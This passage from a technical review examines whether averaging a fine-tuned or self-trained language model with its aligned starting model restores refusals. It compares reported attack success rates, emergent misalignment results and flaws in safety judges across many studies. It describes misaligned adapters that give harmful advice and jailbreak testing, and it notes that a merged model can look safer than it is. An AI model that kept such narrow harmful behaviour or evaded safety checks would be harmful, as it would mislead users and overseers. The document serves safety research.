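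As λ rose from 0 to 1 and beyond, the model's internal activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart. Going past λ = 1 made the model trained with supervised training, which had been the weakest of the three methods, more resistant to artificial jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. The researchers explain this by showing that the weight changes from safety training acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones.

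Extrapolation greatly reduced accuracy in a more realistic test by Hu and colleagues, who merged aligned models with pretrained ones to reduce overconfidence. As λ rose from 1.1 to 2, accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and accuracy on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. Their task vector contained everything the model had learned since pretraining, not just its safety training, so scaling it up distorted many abilities at once.

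A self-trained model has the same problem because its task vector combines the skill gain with safety damage. To increase safety further, a developer would have to extrapolate past the aligned anchor, to λ below zero, and lose more than the whole skill gain. *LoX* (2025) instead extrapolates the safety training of an aligned model to protect it against later fine-tuning. Its safety maps use the extrapolation direction as one axis and the average fine-tuning direction as the other, which is more informative than using random axes.

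### From pretrained to instruction-tuned models

Hu and colleagues also published the most complete sweep with safety scores. They varied λ in steps of 0.1 between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Higher ToxiGen scores are safer. WMDP consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, so lower accuracy is safer. The table shows part of the sweep.

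| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

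On ToxiGen, the aligned models sit on a narrow peak rather than in a basin. Gemma's score fell steeply between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, stayed level to λ = 0.8, and dropped to the pretrained model's score by about λ = 0.5. Qwen lost its entire advantage over its pretrained model in the first step. Skill changed much more gradually. In Gemma's SLERP merges, IFEval accuracy was 77.1% for the aligned model, 76.2% at λ = 0.9 and 47.5% at λ = 0.5.

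Part of the ToxiGen drop may come from the test itself. The pretrained Gemma and its first three mixes all scored exactly 43.2, as they would if they gave the same reply to every item. Hu and colleagues ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, whose standard ToxiGen task asks the model whether a statement is hateful, although they describe ToxiGen as measuring "generative toxicity". If they used that task, the merged models had become worse at recognising hateful statements or at answering in the expected form. The scores would not measure whether the models had become more willing to write such statements. This could also explain why ToxiGen scores fell so abruptly when ASR on the Llama-2 path was flat near the aligned end.

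On ToxiGen, the Qwen mixes narrowly contradicted the claim that any merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model. WMDP also tests this claim. All nine Gemma mixes did worse on it than the pretrained model, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and so did the six Qwen mixes from λ = 0.4 to 0.9. Some of these gaps could be noise, but the claim does not hold in general.

The WMDP scores probably rose for a harmless reason. Merging made Gemma better at answering questions in general, which would also help it answer questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, rose as high as 44.3% after merging, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the aligned one.

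Treating the pretrained model as a "safety floor" because it is already public has a deeper problem. The pretrained model follows instructions poorly (Gemma's IFEval accuracy is 19.4%). A merge that followed instructions well and refused little could be more useful to a criminal than either of the models it combines.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model acquires from narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions about boredom or making money. Self-training could plausibly cause emergent misalignment if the loop rewarded a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests of the model's code.

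Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how averaging affects this behaviour. They used publicly released LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which an earlier project, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. They averaged each adapter with a harmless one rescaled to the same size. An AI judge then read the merged model's answers to general questions, and the researchers counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

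The table shows how much of the medical adapters' broad misalignment remained, where λ is the misaligned adapter's share of the average. In the last two columns, the partner was the financial adapter, which causes the same broad misalignment, and 100% would mean that the merge fell exactly on a straight line between the two.

| λ | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
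|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

Along the path from the harmless model to the misaligned one, misalignment stayed near zero up to the halfway point and then climbed steadily. This looks like a basin around the harmless model that extends halfway to the misaligned one and has a sloping edge. The quadratic argument would predict 25% of the damage at the halfway point, and the halfway mix showed much less, although that argument concerns losses and this test counts answers beyond a threshold.

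The researchers also measured the narrow behaviour, bad advice on questions from the adapter's own subject, and found that it lasted longer than the broad misalignment. For Qwen's medical adapter at λ = 0.6, 37% of the bad medical advice remained but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour was significantly more persistent in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad behaviour in none. Moving the judge's cut-off scores did not change which behaviour lasted longer.

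If we treat the narrow behaviour as a stand-in for a skill that a developer wants to keep, G is 0.37 and R is 0.90 at λ = 0.6. Their sum of 1.27 is better than a one-for-one trade. In this experiment, however, the "skill" was harmful. A developer who checked only for broad misalignment might think the merge had fixed the model even though it still gave dangerous advice to patients. Zhou and Rodolà warn that, for this reason, a merged model can look safer than it is.

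The researchers combined one adapter with another, whereas the proposed remedy averages a trained model with its own starting point. They also ran one control in which they only scaled the adapter down, which for a LoRA adapter is the same as interpolating with the starting model. They report an effect in the same direction. They did not test models in which training had changed all the weights.

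The effect of averaging depended heavily on the partner adapter. When both adapters carried the misalignment, averaging removed almost none of it. A moving anchor that has already picked up the same bad behaviour in earlier rounds would presumably remove just as little. By contrast, one harmless adapter at its natural size removed both the broad and the narrow harm with only a 10% share of the average.

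At least one behaviour changed almost linearly instead of following an S-shaped curve. Zhou and Rodolà also studied adapters for identifying a word that another model has learned to conceal, based on that model's internal activations. Along one line in weight space, the adapters' success rate rose from 9.7% to 23.7% and stayed within 1.4 points of a straight line.

Misalignment can also build up gradually during training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several kinds of narrow harmful data. In most cases, broad misalignment grew roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. They tried different learning-rate schedules on one dataset, but no run learned the narrow task as well while staying much better aligned. This suggests that a developer cannot easily avoid the damage by adjusting the schedule. It doesn't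 show that merging would do better, because they did not test merges and they measured learning by training loss rather than by the share of bad answers.

### Errors in the measurements

The scoring method can also change the shape of a safety curve. When Peng and colleagues interpolated between pretrained Llama-2 and its chat version, the pretrained model seemed to refuse some requests given in the chat model's prompt format. It was only repeating the system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful and illegal content, and the keyword detector misclassified this as a refusal.

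Keyword detectors can also overstate ASR when a model produces nonsense. At α = ±0.5, the perturbed chat model produced strings of unconnected words. These contain no refusal, so the detector would count them as successful attacks even though they would help nobody. ASR near the ends of the plot therefore partly measures the loss of coherent language. This does not explain the whole basin, because the model's text remained fluent up to about α = 0.4 in either direction, and at α = −0.25 it gave a readable answer to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses.

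AI judges don't treat nonsense consistently either. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these letters unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% at its most accurate checkpoint after multiple-choice training, and these single-letter replies may account for much of the rise.

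Other judges would have rated the same model as safe. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) instructs its judge to mark an irrelevant or nonsensical reply as safe if it could do no harm. That rule is reasonable for judging one reply, but on an interpolation path it could make a merged model that can no longer write coherently appear to be the safest point. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers next to every safety score, which would expose most such failures.

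They also recommend setting a capability goal before measuring safety. In their runs, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A study that stopped early would report a loss of safety that a developer training for the best accuracy might never encounter. For example, after the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on science questions, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1% and its harmfulness rate fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

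Comparing merged models fairly means setting a minimum accuracy and comparing ASR only among the models that reach it. Otherwise a λ close to zero will always seem attractive, because it restores the aligned model's refusals by discarding what the model learned. The same rule allows a fair comparison between merging and early stopping.

The choice of questions can reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became safer according to SORRY-Bench but less safe according to a set of requests from BeaverTails. Measuring refusals can also give a different result from measuring harm. All the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on general instructions complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice. In the smallest model, compliance rose during training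 while harmfulness fell.

A fair jailbreak test of a merged model needs new prompts designed against that model. Attackers often tune a jailbreak prompt to one exact set of weights, and merging changes the weights, so old prompts may fail even if the merged model is no more cautious than before. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on six jailbreak prompts that others had designed against it, and four succeeded. Some small random changes to the weights made the attacks much less successful.

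A clear behavioural result can depend on a trivial feature of the training data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment and protect the model from a second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

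### Harms that refusal tests miss

Rao and colleagues also ran their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks that had shown severe damage after recursive self-distillation. It gave no strong signal this time, because the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but their responses to harmful requests had hardly changed. A merging experiment that relied on such a benchmark would find almost the same ASR at both ends of the path. The denominator of the fraction R would then be close to zero, and the curve between the two models would be flat whatever happened to the misalignment.

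Refusal tests can miss harm in ordinary work. A self-trained programming model might decline to write malware but put security holes in a program that a user requested in good faith. An agent might refuse every request in AdvBench and still leak private data while carrying out a routine task. Toxic language in answers to innocent prompts needs its own test, and so does over-refusal.

Zhou and Rodolà tested for emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for. The adapters they studied came with a medical version of these questions, which tests for the narrow harm, and they wrote a financial version themselves. After self-training, a developer could similarly ask general questions and matching ones from the field in which the model trained itself. The field-specific questions are especially important for a merged model, because bad advice persisted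 longest in the field where the model had learned it.

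## Merging a whole fine-tuned model with its starting model

Farn and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of the proposed remedy. They fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data, then averaged each one with the model it had started from. This restored most of the refusals lost in fine-tuning and kept the new skills, but they did not test self-training. Other researchers have merged whole models under different conditions and lost refusals, skills or both.

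### Restoring refusals in Llama-3

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and four tasks: reasoning, medical assistance, programming and tool use. For each task, the researchers trained a rank-8 LoRA correction with three random seeds. They first trained for three passes through the data, but the models had performed better earlier in training, so the researchers report results after 500 steps, or 200 for the smaller tool-use dataset. At eight examples per step, 500 steps cover 4,000 of the 9,000 available training examples.

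Each table cell lists the results for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model, and their linear merge, in that order. The last two results are averages over the three seeds.

| Task | Task score | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 | 0 → 4.25 → 0.64% | 1.22 → 14.80 → 6.38% |
| Medical assistance | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 0 → 30.06 → 0.32% | 1.22 → 38.85 → 4.06% |
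| Programming | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 | 0 → 2.25 → 0.71% | 1.22 → 11.67 → 4.27% |
| Tool use | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 0 → 0.83 → 0.77% | 1.22 → 3.45 → 2.44% |

The merged models kept all of the skill gain on all four tasks (G ≥ 1). On HEx-PHI, the share of lost safety that returned, R, was 0.92 for medical assistance, 0.71 for programming, 0.62 for reasoning and 0.45 for tool use. So merging did better than a one-for-one trade between skill and safety on every task.

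Merging did not fully restore safety. The aligned model answered about four of the 330 HEx-PHI requests harmfully. The medical model answered about 128 harmfully before merging and about 13 after, still about three times as many as the aligned model. The merged reasoning model answered about 21 harmfully. The tool-use result on AdvBench is weak evidence about merging, because the fine-tuned model gave only about four harmful answers to 520 requests even before merging.

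The skill scores need more caution than the safety scores. The programming gain of 0.02 is about three of the 164 problems in the HumanEval test. For medical assistance and tool use, the researchers measured skill with BERTScore, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer. A medical model can score higher by writing more like the doctors in its training data without giving better advice. Reasoning is the clearest case of a real gain because the researchers measured it by accuracy on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

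Averaging may restore refusals so well because harmless fine-tuning leaves most of a model's safety training in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 harmless examples greatly raised ASR, but training on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Adding a fixed prefix, with no further training, lowered ASR from 85.70% to 34.85% in one aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 59.60% to 2.12% in another. A prefix cannot teach a model what is harmful, so the model must have kept its ability to recognize harm. If self-training does the same kind of shallow damage, a merge would only need to reverse a small change. However, the paper did not test merging, and a self-training loop that runs for many rounds might do deeper damage.

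### Choosing λ without a safety test

Farn and colleagues tried λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data, without considering ASR. The method therefore needs no safety data, which is one of its main attractions, but a merge's safety depends on which λ gives the best task score.

They also plotted task score and ASR against λ for the medical model. Both rose with the fine-tuned model's share, and ASR stayed below the fine-tuned model's level throughout. The best compromise was at about λ = 0.5 to 0.6. They describe this as a trade-off rather than a sudden collapse. But if the curves were plotted from the same four values of λ, a sudden jump between two of them would look like a gradual slope.

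The comparison of merging methods shows that choosing λ by skill alone is dangerous. The researchers used the same selection rule for SLERP and DARE.

| Medical model | Task score | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.57 | 30.06% | 38.85% |
| Linear merge | 0.57 | 0.32% | 4.06% |
| SLERP merge | 0.58 | 5.76% | 24.27% |
| DARE merge | 0.58 | 5.61% | 23.41% |

A developer looking only at task scores would have slightly preferred SLERP or DARE, which gave about six times as many harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

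The size of this difference is puzzling. After light fine-tuning, SLERP's arc nearly coincides with the straight line that linear merging follows, and DARE leaves the expected weight changes the same, so all three methods should behave similarly at the same λ. The selection rule may have picked a higher λ for SLERP and DARE, which would explain the table but not the researchers' observation that ASR rose more slowly with λ under linear merging. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is only weak evidence that linear merging is inherently safer.

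A fourth method, Model Stock, sets λ from the geometry of the weights. It averages the three models trained with different seeds, then calculates how far to pull that average towards the anchor. On HEx-PHI, it was safer than linear merging for three of the four tasks, but it kept less skill. Its programming score fell back to the aligned model's 0.72. Using it after self-training would require several runs from the same starting model, which would take much more compute than a simple average.

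### Other models and sizes

Farn and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with a newer Llama model of the same size and with a smaller Gemma model. Each cell again gives the values for the aligned, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order.

| Starting model | Task score | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 0 → 30.06 → 0.32% | 1.22 → 38.85 → 4.06% |
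| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.53 → 0.57 → 0.58 | 2.70 → 4.16 → 0.32% | 5.85 → 9.79 → 1.92% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.52 → 0.55 → 0.57 | 3.68 → 4.75 → 4.55% | 3.04 → 7.03 → 4.60% |

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters and had the same training, yet one lost far more safety than the other. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Gemma recovered a smaller share of its lost safety than either Llama model, but it differs from them in both family and size, and the table cannot separate those effects.

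The merged Llama-3.1 model was safer than the aligned model it came from, giving two harmful answers on AdvBench instead of about 14. Its ASR must therefore have dipped between the two endpoints before rising, which neither the quadratic argument nor a simple refusal threshold predicts. The improvement may be a real benefit of averaging, or the merged model may have answered some requests too vaguely for the WildGuard classifier to count the answers as harmful.

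These models are all small by current standards, with 2 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, and they list larger models and training data contaminated with harmful examples as open questions. The short LoRA runs also limit how well the results apply to self-training, because a self-training loop may update every weight for many rounds, and its task vector could be much longer than one produced by 500 steps on a fixed dataset.

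A second positive result comes from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), which introduces a method called MergeAlign. It interpolates between the weight changes that made a model an expert in some field and those that made another model aligned. For Llama-3 experts in medicine and finance, this improved safety substantially with little or no loss of expertise. If both sets of changes start from the same pretrained model P and their shares add up to 1, then for an expert D and an aligned model A

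P + λ(D − P) + (1 − λ)(A − P) = (1 − λ)A + λD

so the method amounts to averaging the expert with the aligned model. The anchor here need not be the model from which the expert's training began. It does have to be aligned, since the merges with pretrained anchors by Hu and colleagues lowered safety scores instead.

### A misaligned ingredient

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) show in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. Unlike Farn and colleagues, they use safety data to choose each model's share of the merge.

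A self-trained checkpoint that has lost refusals is a bad model in this sense, so the proposed remedy always involves merging a bad model. Merging can still work. The medical version of Llama-3 was also a bad model, with an attack success rate of 39% on HEx-PHI, and averaging it with its starting model reduced this to 4%. But recursive self-distillation raised compliance with harmful requests above 90%, and nobody has published merges of those models.

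Self-training on harmless tasks could produce such an ingredient without anyone noticing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrites harmless instructions so that an aligned model tends to refuse them, then trains the model on ordinary, harmless answers. The paper studies when this shift from refusing to complying carries over to harmful requests. A self-training loop might cause the same shift by accident. For example, if a model sometimes refuses a programming question that merely sounds dangerous, a filter that checks for correct code would discard the refusals and keep the solutions, so the next round of training would teach the model to comply.

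The number of drifted models in the merge matters too. If a developer averages the aligned model equally with k self-trained checkpoints, the checkpoints' combined share is

λ = k ÷ (k + 1)

With three checkpoints, λ is 0.75. If their damage came from the same early rounds, averaging them with one another will not remove it, and adding more checkpoints from the same run would make the merge less safe. Zhou and Rodolà similarly found that averaging two adapters with the same broad misalignment removed almost none of it.

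### Behaviours of unequal size

Averaging can also preserve one behaviour and erase another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT. They trained one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness, using the CARES dataset, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, using WildJailbreak. They then merged the two in equal shares.

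| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The merge kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the classification accuracy. Guessing at random among four levels would score about 25%, so the merged model probably failed to give usable labels. TIES did even worse, with 0.6% of labels correct.

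The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other out. But in every layer, the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large as those from classification training. Refusal training therefore accounts for about 95% of the squared length of the combined change. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger update overwhelmed the smaller one.

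The researchers' follow-up casts some doubt on this explanation. The refusal model had learned from about 262,000 examples and the classifier from about 9,000, so they retrained the refusal model on 9,000. This cut the share of its weights that had changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. If the size of these changes were the main cause, classification should have recovered, but in the linear merge it fell slightly to 10.5%. It partly recovered only with DARE-TIES, a combination of the two methods, reaching 20.0%, and that merge refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks. The researchers still read the rerun as support for their explanation, partly because outcomes changed with DARE-TIES.

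A simpler explanation is that an equal merge adds only half of each task vector to the original Gemma, and half of the classifier's task vector may not be enough to make the model produce labels. Merging the classifier with the original Gemma alone would test this, because it would halve the classifier's task vector without adding anything else. That control is missing, and it is the same operation proposed for self-trained models.

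When the anchor is the starting model, there is only one task vector after self-training, so no second vector can overwhelm it, but its effects on skill and refusal could still be unbalanced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-training moves the margin for solving a problem from −1 to +0.5 and the margin for refusing a harmful request from 4 to −10, where the model succeeds above zero. If both margins change linearly as λ rises, the model stops refusing at λ = 0.29 but starts solving the problem only at λ = 0.67. The halfway mix would comply with the request and still fail the problem. In Farn and colleagues' tests, the skills survived and the refusals returned, but a loop that improved skill only slightly while greatly weakening refusals might produce the opposite result.

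### Merging with reasoning models

Farn and colleagues' models improved at reasoning by a few points. Larger gains usually come from training a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and those gains may be harder to preserve. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write such chains, with safety-tuned versions of ordinary instruction-trained models. The table gives their results for a pair of 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems, and the last row is the ASR on HarmBench.

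| Test | Safety model | Reasoning model | Linear merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.74% | 86.43% | 50.57% |
| MATH | 76.60% | 92.40% | 80.80% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 63.33% | 13.33% |
| HumanEval | 78.80% | 95.73% | 89.02% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.31% | 48.15% | 13.33% |
| HarmBench ASR | 6% | 21% | 10% |

On GSM8K, the merged model scored 25 points lower than the worse of the two models. It also scored below both on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so averaging lost more than reasoning training had gained. It kept 27% of the difference between the two models on MATH and 60% on HumanEval. It recovered about 73% of the difference in attack success rate on HarmBench.

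This pattern is hard to explain as a general loss of reasoning. A model that can solve 81% of the competition-style problems in MATH should solve more than half of the school problems in GSM8K. Its text was also fluent as measured by perplexity, at 6.41 compared with 6.63 for the safety model. The GSM8K score may be low partly because the scoring software did not recognise the format of some answers. The poor AIME and LiveCodeBench results are more consistent with a real loss of ability on problems that need long reasoning.

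Results at 32 billion parameters depended on the reasoning model. Merging with DeepSeek's distilled model restored safety but removed the gain on GSM8K: the merged model's HarmBench ASR was 6%, compared with 26% for DeepSeek's model, and it scored 82.34% on GSM8K, almost the same as the safety model's 83.02%. A merge with QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 28.28% on GSM8K and 15.20% on MATH, but 89.02% on HumanEval.

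The 7-billion-parameter results were worse, but they are less relevant and less reliable. Yang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B as the common starting point for both models. According to the distances listed by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the reasoning model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two models had less shared training than the method assumes. Some of the scores also look like copying errors. The linear merges with a safety model and with a biomedical model have the same GSM8K score and the same MATH score to two decimal places, although they combine different weights.

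One of these smaller merges, the DARE merge, looked safe only because it could no longer write sensible answers. It had an ASR of 0% on HarmBench, but it solved only 0.53% of GSM8K problems and had a perplexity of more than 500,000.

To avoid these losses, Yang and colleagues merge only some of the weight changes. They run 100 reasoning examples through the reasoning model and 100 safety examples through the safety model, and use the size of each weight's gradient to measure how strongly the loss responds to it. They take the reasoning model's changes to the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients and the safety model's changes to the 5% with the largest. They leave out any weight that appears in both sets and add the remaining changes to the pretrained model at full strength. The merged 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.44% on GSM8K and 46.67% on AIME, with a HarmBench ASR of 3%.

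To check whether the weights that least affect the loss carry reasoning ability, the researchers added only the low-gradient changes, covering 10% of the weights, to Qwen2.5-7B. Its GSM8K score reached 83.18%. When they added the high-gradient changes instead, performance collapsed. This supports the selection rule for these models, but the rule requires safety data and gradient calculations, which a plain average does not.

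Merging would usually harm a self-trained checkpoint less than it harmed these reasoning models. Neither model in Yang and colleagues' merges was the other's starting point, so averaging weakened the reasoning training and also added half of an unrelated update. Merging a self-trained model with its own starting model only weakens the self-training. The risk increases if self-training turns a model that gives short answers into one that reasons for thousands of words, because the merged model might start a long derivation and fail to finish it. A test made up of short problems might miss this.

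### Long training

Self-training can continue for many rounds, while most merging experiments stop training early. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested whether longer training makes models harder to merge. They trained Qwen 3.5 experts in mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, at sizes of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each expert, they found the number of training steps, T*, that gave the lowest validation loss, and saved checkpoints from 0.25 to 5 times T*. They then merged the five experts at each stage.

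Simple averaging worked best with experts trained for less than T*. By 5 times T*, its average accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 points. The 4-billion-parameter merge fell from 64.8% to 20.3% on GSM8K, below the 61.6% the model had scored before any of this training. Accuracy with TIES instead rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7% at 3 times T*.

Refusals followed a similar pattern. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that the 4-billion-parameter merges refused, so higher is safer.

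| Merging method | 0.25 × T* | T* | 3 × T* | 5 × T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| Greedy soup | 22.5% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |

Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that overtrained experts contain many small, conflicting changes, which TIES removes and simple averaging leaves in. They support this with an analysis of the experts' errors. How much each method scales down the changes probably matters too. With five experts, simple averaging multiplies the safety expert's changes by only 0.2, while the other methods can keep more of them. That could explain why simple averaging retained fewer refusals even at T*, but not why it got so much worse with longer training.

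Another problem with the greedy soup was that it selected experts by accuracy, so it could leave out the safety expert if including it made the merge less accurate. Farn and colleagues' rule for choosing λ has the same weakness.

A long self-training run clearly meets the condition of long training, but the experiment otherwise differs from the proposed remedy. The remedy involves only one trained model, so there are no conflicts between experts, and the advantage of TIES may not carry over. Its refusals also come from the anchor, whereas in the experiment they came partly from a safety expert that was itself overtrained. The paper does not report how often the original Qwen models refused HarmBench requests, so the results cannot show how much of the lost safety was restored by averaging.

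The experts also stayed fairly close together. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the loss barrier between pairs of them grew steadily with training but remained below 0.35 even at 5 times T*. They attribute this to LoRA, which limits how the weights can change. Self-training that updates every weight has no such limit. Horoi and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that overtraining also worsened TIES and DARE merges of CLIP and T5 models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

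Farn and colleagues could merge early checkpoints because their models' skills peaked early. If a model in a self-training loop is still improving after many rounds, stopping early would forgo the later gains, so the developer would have to merge a checkpoint trained for much longer than any of theirs.

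## Restoring safety through chosen directions and layers

Several methods change only the layers or directions that seem responsible for safety, with the aim of restoring refusals with less loss of skill than a whole-model merge. They often succeed, but most need extra material, such as harmful examples or a second safety-trained model. Their success is also hard to explain, because one detailed study found no directions in the weights that are specific to safety. All the experiments used models that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, not self-training.

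### Adding a safety vector

RESTA leaves the fine-tuned model's task vector whole and adds a second vector to it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, write the repair as

θ_restored = θ_trained + γ (θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

θ_unsafe is a copy of the aligned model that the researchers have trained to answer harmful questions. The difference in brackets is the safety vector, and γ sets how much of it to add. The idea is that fine-tuning adds a useful change and also a step away from safety, and the safety vector cancels the second. The pretrained model would be a poor substitute for the unsafe copy, because alignment training teaches helpfulness as well as safety and the difference would contain both.

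The unsafe copy was Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The repaired models had been fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics, and every repair used γ = 0.5. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on two sets of questions.

| Training method | Questions | Aligned model | Fine-tuned | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
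| LoRA | CatQA | 2.18% | 33.57% | 13.22% |
| LoRA | HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 18.21% | 5.85% |
| All weights | CatQA | 2.18% | 22.16% | 4.68% |
| All weights | HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 10.60% | 1.54% |

HarmfulQA is a fairer test than CatQA because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA. After full fine-tuning, RESTA restored almost all of the lost safety on HarmfulQA and barely changed math and coding performance. GSM8K accuracy went from 31.39% to 31.84%, and HumanEval accuracy went from 18.29% to 17.68%, a difference of one problem. The vector transferred less well to other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, it reduced the rate of harmful answers after LoRA training from 55.13% to 37.78%. The aligned model's rate was 15.32%, so the vector restored only 44% of the lost safety (R = 0.44).

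### A separate λ for every weight

Subspace-oriented model fusion, or SOMF, goes back to the aligned model and adds only selected parts of the task vector. For a single fine-tuned model, the method of Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, amounts to

θ_restored = θ_aligned + λ (m ⊙ τ)

where m is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for every weight in the task vector τ, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A value of 0 returns that weight to its aligned setting. SOMF is therefore interpolation in which every weight has its own λ.

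The researchers learn the mask by direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Gradient descent can't train a mask whose values are strictly 0 or 1, so they train a smooth, randomised approximation of it. The mask has one learned value for each weight in the task vector, which makes SOMF closer to a restricted kind of safety training than to a merge that takes little compute.

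They first gave safety training to WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on five tasks like those in the RESTA experiments. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers with those of a base model, and a higher score means that it rated the tested model's answers safer. On CatQA, the average score fell from 76.15 to 37.19 after fine-tuning and rose to 77.10 with the better of two masks. On questions from BeaverTails, it fell from 52.78 to 8.41 and recovered only to 33.68. The repair largely preserved task skills, with accuracy going from 10.3% to 10.5% on GSM8K and from 12.8% to 11.7% on HumanEval. The repaired model scored slightly higher on CatQA than the aligned model had before fine-tuning, so the mask may have added some safety from the new preference data as well as restoring what was lost.

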